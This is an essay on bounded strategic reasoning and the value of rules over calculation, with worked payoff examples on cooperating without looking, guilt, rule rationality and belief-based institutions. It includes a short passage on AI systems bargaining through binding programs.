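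People don't always learn to play an equilibrium quickly from their own experience. In *Measuring attention and strategic behavior in games with private information*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2009) found that play moved only modestly towards equilibrium over 40 trials, and that people often didn't look at payoffs they would have needed to calculate it.

Simplifying the game seems more reliable. Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012) studied bargaining that might end after any round, and found that people who began with the shortest games reasoned backward at first. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, moved play further from equilibrium just by making information less available. Qu, Doshi and Goodie, in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, cite evidence that people reason more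 deeply when one player's gain is the other's loss, since they then have fewer numbers to keep in mind.

People may also reason more strategically when their attention is drawn to the opponent. Camerer describes a game in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same outcome, and each prefers a different one. When they chose at the same time, 62 per cent of players in the first role chose their own favourite, and 35 per cent of those in the second role chose the other player's favourite. These figures rose to 88 and 70 per cent when the second player knew that the first had already chosen, but not what the choice was. Camerer suspects that people think more carefully about the motives of somebody who has already moved. But a custom of giving way to whoever came first would have the same effect, as it does among animals that respect each other's territories.

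Researchers usually attribute shallow reasoning to limited ability, as Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) point out in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* But the bargainers needed only a short lesson to reason further, which suggests that limited ability can't be the whole explanation. People may also stop because the next step doesn't occur to them, because it isn't worth the effort, or because they don't expect others to take it.

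### Equilibrium as thought and as prediction

Equilibrium wrongly describes how most people think when they meet a new game, but this doesn't make them irrational. Crawford argues that the clear departures from equilibrium in his guessing games come from players who hold simple beliefs about other people and respond correctly to those beliefs. In Nagel's game, a guess of 22 fitted the incentives much better than the equilibrium guess of 0. Because the best response to real opponents may be far from equilibrium, somebody who holds the outside view shouldn't treat distance from equilibrium as a measure of how strategic a person is.

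Equilibrium predicts behaviour poorly in some first encounters but often well after long practice. Crawford remarks that with enough experience in a stable environment, even amoebas usually converge to equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* likewise notes that learning strongly tends to lead to equilibrium, while the reasoning needed to reach it at the first attempt is often implausibly complex. The experiments therefore don't count against an economist who treats equilibrium as the result of learning and applies it to well-practised behaviour such as penalty kicks.

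These results are a problem for Gul and Pesendorfer's advice to leave mental processes out of economics. An economist who assumes equilibrium could explain the high bargaining offers entirely by a taste for fairness, but would then expect the same people to make equilibrium offers to a program that has no feelings, and they don't. Crawford makes the same point about his guessing games, where preferences inferred from one game would predict behaviour in another only by coincidence. He gives the example of a start-up entering one of Microsoft's markets. The two firms have no long history of encounters to learn from, so forecasting Microsoft's response requires some account of how its managers think.

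## When following a rule pays better than calculating

Many of the untrained bargainers barely glanced at the sums for later rounds. Economists usually assume that more calculation does no harm apart from the effort it takes, so they might call this lazy or a sensible saving of effort, but rarely an advantage. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved a version of this assumption for information. A person who decides alone can't do worse on average by learning more, since she can ignore what she learns. Heller and Winter (2013) point out in *Rule Rationality* that the result doesn't generally hold in games, unless one side's gain is always the other's loss. Other players may respond to what a player knows.

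One of their examples is a chain store that ignores how many competitors it still has to face. The shopkeeper who earns 10 alone, 5 by sharing and 2 by fighting shows how this helps. Suppose that after each year there is a nine in ten chance that another trader will consider opening on his street, so he always expects nine more on average. If a trader opens, fighting him and keeping out all the later ones is worth 2 + 9 × 10 = 92, while sharing with him and everyone after him is worth 5 + 9 × 5 = 50. The shopkeeper would therefore fight, so the traders stay away. Even a trader who knows he is the last stays away, because the shopkeeper doesn't know this and would still fight him.

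Now somebody gives the shopkeeper a complete list of the traders to come, and the traders find out that he has it. He would share the market with the last trader on the list, so Selten's chain-store argument applies again, from the last name back to the first. Every trader opens a shop, and the shopkeeper's income halves. Promising not to read the list helps only if the traders believe him.

### Cooperating without looking

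We tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game between two players, here called Nora and Sam. In each round Nora receives a sealed envelope with a note of how strong her temptation to let Sam down is. She decides whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Sam sees both decisions and either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

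If Nora cooperates, she gets *a* and Sam gets *b*. If she defects, Sam gets a negative payoff *d*, and she gets *c*ₗ when the temptation is low or *c*ₕ when it is high. Both *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ are greater than *a*. The temptation is low with probability *p*, and it is low more often than high. Sam would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low, which means that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is negative.

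Suppose Sam leaves if Nora either looks or defects. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

The left side is what Nora can expect from the whole relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If Sam doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, cooperation requires more:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ

The relationship must now be worth more than the largest temptation, because Nora will know when she is facing it.

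For example, let *a* and *b* be 1, *w* be 0.9 and *d* be −6. The temptation is 4 in four rounds out of five and 20 in the fifth. The relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each of them, the average temptation is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2, and the largest is 20. The first condition holds and the second doesn't. These are their expected totals, with Nora's first:

| Nora's rule | Sam leaves if she looks or defects | Sam leaves only if she defects |
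|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Look, then always cooperate | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 4.8, −0.4 | 17.1, −1.4 |
| Always defect | 7.2, −6 | 7.2, −6 |

If Sam tolerates looking, Nora's best rule is to cooperate until the 20 turns up and then take it, which leaves Sam worse off than if they had never been partners. If he doesn't tolerate it, he leaves once she looks, so she might as well defect, but she then earns only 7.2 on average instead of 10. With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation without looking is possible once *a* reaches 0.72, while cooperation with looking requires an *a* of at least 2.

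The agents in the model don't have to work this out. Hoffman and colleagues also used the replicator equation to let the rules spread through two populations according to their payoffs, with 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of *a*. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, but others ended with everyone defecting, which is always an equilibrium. People might therefore learn to find it distasteful to consider how much they would lose by helping a friend, as in the hidden games that Hoffman and Yoeli described later.

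Some evidence suggests that people judge each other this way. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read about someone who returned a lost wallet, and thought better of that person if they did so without hesitating. This supports the claim about trust, but not the claim that trust arose because large temptations are rare and harmful. The model also applies only to a person's own costs and benefits. We want a politician to consider how many people a war will kill, but not how it will affect the next election.

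### Guilt, promises and the moment of temptation

Emotions may make people trustworthy even if they do look at what they could gain by cheating. Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage where trust matters. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells his example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the accounts, and each could easily cheat the other.

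Suppose two cooks are thinking of opening a restaurant together. Each would earn 3 by working alone and 5 in an honest partnership, while a cheat would earn 8 and leave an honest partner with −2. If guilt feels as bad as losing 4, cheating is worth only 8 − 4 = 4 to a cook with a conscience. That is less than the 5 she would earn honestly, so she stays honest. But she benefits from her conscience only if others can tell that she has one. If half of all possible partners are cheats, joining a stranger is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 to an honest cook, who would do better alone. Now suppose cheats blush three times out of four when they promise to be honest, and honest people never blush. Then four out of five people who don't blush are honest, and joining one of them is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, which is more than an honest cook would earn alone.

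Anger can work in the same way. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that it makes people punish a cheat even when calm calculation would show that doing so isn't worth it. A shopkeeper with a bad enough temper would fight even the last trader on the list, so the list would not harm him.

Frank's account depends on signals that are hard to fake, such as blushing, because a cheat who learned to control them would do very well. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports that small talk with a stranger doesn't reveal whether that person will defect. People who open a restaurant together have usually known each other for longer, so the result limits Frank's account more than it refutes it.

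The philosopher David Gauthier thought that reason could lead people to keep their bargains without the help of guilt. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for themselves given what others do, with constrained maximizers, who keep their side of a bargain with anyone they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Suppose honest cooks recognise constrained maximizers every time and straightforward ones three times out of four. A constrained maximizer earns 5 in a partnership. A straightforward one earns 8 by cheating a partner a quarter of the time and 3 by working alone the rest of the time, for an average of 8 × 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 4.25. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, and therefore rational to keep the bargain.

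Critics reply that a rational agent would defect once the restaurant is open and her partner trusts her. At that point cheating earns 8 and honesty earns 5, and her reasons for becoming trustworthy no longer apply. If she can foresee this, she may not be able to become a constrained maximizer at all, just as someone who foresees refusing Kavka's toxin can't intend to drink it. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man takes a drug that makes him very irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence isn't, so a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it produces are irrational. Gauthier therefore needs a further argument to show that his case is different.

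Frank's honest cook doesn't face this problem, because her guilt changes what she wants and makes honesty her best choice even when she is tempted. The difficulty with her case is evolutionary. Hoffman and colleagues report the criticism that people could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. Their own model requires only that nobody can look secretly, not that anyone is bound tomorrow. Nora is free to defect in every round, but as long as she hasn't looked, she has no reason to, because she expects 10 from cooperating and 7.2 from defecting. This makes cooperation without looking the most secure of the three solutions, provided that others can tell when someone looks. They often can when looking means asking a question or taking a long time to answer, but a quick, silent calculation could easily go unnoticed.

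### Rational rules and rational acts

The game theorist Robert Aumann's defence of rules does not depend on anyone being able to see how a decision is made. His lecture *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* (2008) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or gets nothing. In an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, pairs of students who would never meet had 100 marks to divide, and some students turned down offers of 20 marks.

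Rejecting the 20 marks is irrational as a single act, since 20 marks are better than none and nobody would know who had accepted them. Aumann proposed that people follow rules that usually serve them well instead of calculating the best act each time. Here the rule is "don't let people kick you in the stomach". People follow it out of pride and a desire for revenge, much as they eat out of hunger without considering how much energy they need. The rule works in everyday life because word gets around about those who accept insulting offers.

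Suppose a woman is offered a share of 100 marks ten times, nine times by acquaintances who gossip and once by a stranger in a laboratory. Acquaintances offer 40 to someone known to refuse small shares and 10 to someone known to take anything, while the stranger offers 20. If she always refuses small shares, she earns 9 × 40 = 360. If she always accepts, she earns 9 × 10 + 20 = 110. She would earn the most, 380, by refusing small shares from acquaintances and accepting the stranger's 20. Aumann agreed, and said he would advise the student to take the 20 marks, though he admitted he might not do so himself. He was describing how people behave, not recommending it.

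The example also shows a weakness in the idea. "Refuse small shares unless nobody will find out" is a rule too, and if rules can be as specific as we like, the best rule picks the best act every time. Aumann therefore has to explain why people's rules stay crude. He argues that evolution and learning adapt rules to common situations, and laboratory games are rare. He described an experiment in which bees learned that blue artificial flowers held nectar and yellow ones did not. When the experimenter switched the nectar to the yellow flowers, the bees kept visiting the blue ones until they starved. Young bees can learn which flowers to visit and older ones can't, which does no harm in a meadow where the nectar stays in the same kind of flower.

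This explanation is plausible, but we can easily invent a suitable rule after the fact for almost any mistake. *Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) argues that such evolutionary explanations have a limited scope, and that rule rationality is a call for more of them rather than a new paradigm. To test such an explanation, we would need to know in advance which situations a person's rule treats as alike.

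Heller and Winter add that treating different situations alike can be useful if others know about it. In one example, a responder is equally likely to face an ultimatum or a game in which she can make the last offer. If she plays each game separately, she gets nothing in the first and everything in the second. If her opponent knows that she refuses less than half in either game, she gets half both times. Her average payoff is the same either way, but the rule fits what people do in ultimatum experiments. In the chain-store example, however, ignoring the difference between an early rival and the last one is clearly profitable.

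### Institutions that depend on belief

A whole society can also depend on people not calculating. In medieval Europe, courts sometimes settled doubtful cases by making the accused plunge a hand into boiling water, believing that God would protect the innocent. Harwick (2020), in *Inside and Outside Perspectives on Institutions*, draws on the economist Peter Leeson's explanation of why this may have worked. Innocent believers expected protection, so they agreed to the ordeal, while guilty ones expected to be burned and refused. Anyone who agreed was therefore probably innocent, and priests could, knowingly or not, make the ordeal milder. Leeson found that a large proportion of people passed. If the guilty had understood the procedure, they would have agreed too, and priests could not have used agreement to judge who was innocent.

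Harwick calls the believers' account of such an institution the inside perspective, and Leeson's kind of explanation the outside perspective. (These are different from the inside and outside views of strategy.) He argues that large-scale cooperation always needs some people who hold an inside perspective. Suppose ten people each have a dollar to keep or put into a common fund, which triples the money and divides it equally among them. If all contribute, each ends up with $3. But each dollar contributed returns only 30 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish calculator keeps hers. Punishing those who don't contribute could solve this, but punishing is a burden on whoever does it and benefits everyone, so a calculator would leave it to others.

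People who contribute because they fear God, or simply think it right, can still do better than calculators if they mostly live among others like them. For example, one group might have nine believers and one calculator, while another has one believer and nine calculators.

| | Each believer gets | Each calculator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nine believers, one calculator | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| One believer, nine calculators | 0.3 | 1.3 |

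Within each group the calculators do better, but across both groups believers average 2.46 and calculators 1.54. Harwick's argument depends on this kind of sorting, or on competition between groups. Without either, calculators who pretend to believe would gradually take over. Harwick thinks keeping the groups apart requires people who get satisfaction from punishing or excluding those who don't cooperate. If there are enough of these punishers, cooperation really is in most people's interest.

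The argument supports beliefs and preferences that produce cooperation, but not false beliefs in particular. Harwick accepts that people who cared enough about cooperating for its own sake would not need the "noble lie", though he doubts that such a preference would survive much cheating. He also does not defend every traditional belief. In an isolated society, nothing eliminates harmful customs such as human sacrifice, and the people who practise them may be just as sincere.

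### Refusing to look on purpose

Hoffman's cooperators and Harwick's believers do well without working out why. But a bargainer can also refuse information because she has calculated that having it would hurt her. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers advanced AI systems that bargain through programs. Each program is a binding commitment whose demands can depend on the other side's program. Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's program on a server before he commits to his own.

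Alice can anticipate that if Bob looks first, he probably means to adapt to whatever he finds, so she gains by adding a clause that demands more if he has looked. Suppose they are dividing 10 and she demands 7 if he looks, which leaves him 3. If he commits to demanding 5 without looking, he gets 5 if their demands are compatible and nothing if they conflict. Committing blindly is better for him if the chance of compatible demands is above 3/5. If that chance is 7/10, he gets 3.5 on average instead of 3, but there is a 3/10 chance of a conflict that looking would have prevented.

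A program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's has the same problem, because she can demand more from it too. DiGiovanni concludes that the ability to make binding commitments doesn't guarantee that two capable bargainers will agree. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable, or that risking it is always rational.

Nora and Bob both do better by not looking, because the other player would respond if they looked. But looking would tell Nora about her own temptation, and her ignorance protects Sam, whereas Bob's ignorance protects only his own share and puts both sides at some risk. Nora may also have come to her rule differently, just by feeling that it is wrong to weigh what she would give up. DiGiovanni explains Bob's choice entirely by the consequences Bob expects from each option, and warns against explanations such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" unless someone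 can explain why Bob would reason that way.

### The act, the rule and what selected it

On the outside view, both Nora and Bob are strategic, but the view has to specify whether the rule or the individual act must fit the incentives. Nora's rule is a best response to Sam's, although following it means giving up a fortune on the day the envelope contains 20. The student's refusal of 20 marks doesn't fit the incentives of the laboratory, but the rule behind it may fit those of ordinary life. A supporter of the outside view can therefore call the rule strategic and the refusal a mistake, as Aumann in effect does. Harwick's believers are harder for this view to classify. If nobody punishes those who keep their money, each believer loses 0.7 by contributing, so the rule fits the group's interests rather than her own, just as an infected ant's climbing fits the interests of the fluke it carries.

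On the intermediate view, whether a rule is strategic depends on what information it uses. A player whose rule is never to open the envelope can't respond to what is in it. A responder who would refuse a fifth of any sum, however large, also fails Wright and Leyton-Brown's condition that players avoid options that are much worse for them. Bob's decision whether to look depends on what Alice stands to gain, so it uses the kind of information this view requires.

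On the inside view, Bob is a strategist because he chose his rule by comparing its expected consequences. When his program later demands 5, it carries out his plan and needs no foresight. If Nora merely finds it distasteful to look, she isn't a strategist, and neither is the learning or selection that gave her the feeling, since it involved no foresight. Aumann's human example of a planned rule is Selten, who decided in rainy Germany never to think about the weather again and so always carried an umbrella, even in the Negev desert in summer.

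Nora might become a strategist too if she read about the envelope game and decided to stop calculating. But this may not work if she can change her mind. Bob's program is binding, so it doesn't matter that he calculated before committing to it. Nora can always go back to calculating, and Sam may suspect she will when the stakes are high enough. Hoffman and colleagues trace this suspicion to the biologist Robert Trivers, who wrote in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, since he may later calculate that he would gain by cheating.
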